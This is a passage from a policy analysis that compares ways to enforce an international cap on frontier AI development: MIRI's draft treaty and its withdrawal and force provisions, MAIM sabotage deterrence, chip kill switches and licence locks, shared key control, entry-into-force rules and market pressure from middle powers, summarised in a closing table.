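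Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with existing chips could break out of their agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding the industry from nothing might take a decade or more. But the other side could also use its existing chips to respond quickly. If both sides dismantled their chips, cheating and catching up would both take longer, and intelligence agencies would have more time to detect the cheating.

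Under the draft, a state could not lawfully respond in this way. A party that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. The text makes no exception for a party that leaves because another has cheated. Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to be difficult in case one departure sets off a race, but a state with thousands of chips and a cheating rival would be unlikely to hand them over.

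Matching withdrawal is of little use against a small state. The United States would not frighten Kenya by threatening to resume training, and actually resuming it would end the cap for everyone. A small state that discovered American cheating could leave the agreement, but it would have no frontier programme to resume.

### The use of force in the draft agreement

As a last resort, the MIRI draft would let any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or company, inside or outside the agreement. The party would need credible evidence that a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence was under way or imminent. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

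The draft would require these actions to be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, they should follow milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other parties would agree not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

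A dispute between parties would normally start with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then ordered a challenge inspection, the state would have 24 hours to grant access. These deadlines are much shorter than in most arms agreements. But a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit before the explanation was due, so a nervous government might claim an emergency and attack first.

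The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre in a smaller country by mistake, the Council would need American consent to condemn the attack. The smaller country would have promised not to retaliate against a justified strike, but it would have no independent body to rule that this one was unjustified.

A state that never joined would not have promised even that. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and say that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Many governments reject self-defence against a threat that has not yet become an attack, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of states outside it. The drafters reply that states will act against such a danger anyway, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They may restrain a careful government, but they could also give an aggressive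 one a ready-made justification.

The draft's precedents all involve weaker states. They include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. When North Korea left the NPT and tested a nuclear device, it faced sanctions, which Scher and colleagues admit did not stop its programme. A government planning a forbidden AI project could conclude that it should get nuclear weapons first.

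### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy.

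A rival would first spy on the project and issue warnings. It could then interfere covertly, launch a cyberattack on the data centre and, if that failed, strike the building or its power supply. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one.

Comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence can mislead, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to stop a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it instead to the American effort to keep Iran from getting a bomb. They add that the victim need not be able to identify the saboteur, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter.

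Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either side would know when to act. Everyone recognises a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, and China would have trouble deciding which step should trigger an attack. It might also misjudge what a model can do or miss a hidden project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion would be recognisable, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never specified how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That reply works better for attacks than for research, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid but may not know which training run its rival will regard as a bid for dominance.

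Enforcement also depends on how fast AI progresses. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis bases the argument for interdiction on a level of progress that outsiders can detect and stop in time. He thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, and that if these prove wrong, inspections could help states agree on an earlier trigger for interdiction.

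Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses the same thing it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that repeated warnings would expose its intentions. Their answer gives good reason to expect delay, but it is weak evidence that the state would stop.

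Any delay from sabotage may also be temporary. Destroying a data centre does not undo improvements in algorithms, which *Against racing to AGI* expects will eventually make the largest sites unnecessary. The paper also warns that AI companies could learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage. That would leave missile strikes, and a government that struck an ordinary data centre, mistaking it for the site of a dangerous project, could start a war between nuclear powers.

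That danger is the main reason to doubt the threat against a strong state. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear doctrine of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected China to back down, they would ignore its warnings. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, though not obviously riskier than sabotage without agreed rules.

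Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger to the race itself. They think states that feared domination would consider preventive attacks even if no one had proposed a doctrine, so it is better to agree on warnings, limits and inspections beforehand. They are probably right that states would be tempted, but it is much less certain whether a doctrine would make them more cautious or more willing to strike.

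*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. Samoa and Zambia can do neither. A member of the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone that helped China sabotage an American data centre might lose its US assurance against nuclear attack, because the United States attached a condition to that assurance about attacks made with a nuclear power's help.

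Two proposals from RAND researchers would reduce the incentive to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Resilience could prevent a war over AI, but it would also protect a state that broke a cap.

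### Joint custody of chips

Scher and colleagues describe three stronger devices that they left out of their draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they stopped working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
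- Countries could place important data centres in a third state, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

The licence is the closest technical equivalent to snapback. The chips would stop working unless it was renewed, and the offender could not veto a refusal to renew, so enforcement would not require a missile strike. But, as with tracking software, a government that held the chips might defeat the locks, and the locks would not affect chips already sold.

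An adversary could use a kill switch at the start of an unrelated war, or a hacker could steal access to it. The switch would cut off AI services to hospitals and banks along with the forbidden project. The more a country depended on AI, the less willing it would be to give a rival this power.

Hosting a country's chips abroad works as a limit only if the host is willing to confront that country. Suppose Switzerland held a large American data centre and the United States broke the cap. The Swiss could cut off the electricity, but the United States could respond with tariffs or use other chips at home. The arrangement would restrain the United States only if most of its computing power were abroad, and no American government has shown any interest in that.

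### Spreading control over several states

Control could also pass to a larger group of governments. If five governments held the keys to a licence and three had to approve each renewal, no single government could shut down another's chips, and an offender among the five would need two others to approve its renewal. The choice of governments would matter as much as the number. If the United States held one key and its allies the Netherlands and South Korea held two others, it might need only their votes to keep its chips running.

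The great powers would still have to hand over the keys. After that, breaking the agreement would at least require a visible act, such as removing the locks, rather than a quiet change of policy.

### Waiting for all the leading states

An agreement could avoid putting cautious states at a disadvantage by taking effect only when every leading AI state had joined. This would give each of them a veto, as with the test-ban treaty. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a less rigid rule, requiring 55 ratifications, including developed countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Rejection by the United States did not block it, but it could not then take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

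A similar rule based on computing power would help less. If the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, no threshold above 25 per cent can be met without it. A threshold above 85 per cent would also give China a veto. A threshold of 25 per cent or less would let other states start without the United States, as Latin American states started early by waiving their treaty's conditions, but their cap would not apply to most of the world's AI computing power.

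### Pressure from middle powers

Countries without frontier developers could still help enforce limits by restricting access to their markets. MIRI suggests that a coalition could ban AI services from countries outside it, so that companies there could not undercut firms that obey the rules. The European Union, Japan, India and Brazil could in principle refuse models that exceeded the cap, and they would not need a Security Council vote to do so. American companies would lose customers, which might give them a reason to lobby for the agreement.

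But middle powers would have to withstand retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers began to run short of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A group would be harder to punish than one country, but a great power could offer separate deals to the members with the most to lose.

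Monitoring would also be expensive. MIRI expects the United States and China to pay for much of it at first, because small countries have less money and weaker intelligence services. A coalition formed to pressure those two countries would have to pay for its own monitoring.

### The instruments compared

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that inspectors or intelligence agencies have already found the violation.

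| Instrument | Against a small state | Against the United States or China | What it needs from the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Strong over several years, weak against a project that already has its chips | Slows China; hardly usable against the United States | A steady export policy and action against smuggling |
| Snapback sanctions | Strong if both great powers apply them | Very weak, with no earlier sanctions to restore | Consent in advance and compliance afterwards |
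| Matching withdrawal | Of little use | Useful between the two if each could catch up in time | Chips and staff ready to resume |
| Sabotage or force | Often possible, but open to abuse | Might delay a project, at the risk of nuclear war | Restraint in using it and willingness to accept limits |
| Joint custody of chips | Strong for new chips if the locks hold | Potentially strong, but untested | Permission to install locks or switches, or to host chips abroad |
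| Control shared among several states | Strong | Moderate if the other governments are independent | Surrender of the sole right to decide |
| Entry into force only with all leading states | Does not punish violations | Does not punish violations, but avoids one-sided restraint | Ratification by each of them |
| Pressure from middle powers | Moderate to strong | Weak to moderate | No retaliation, or too little to split the group |
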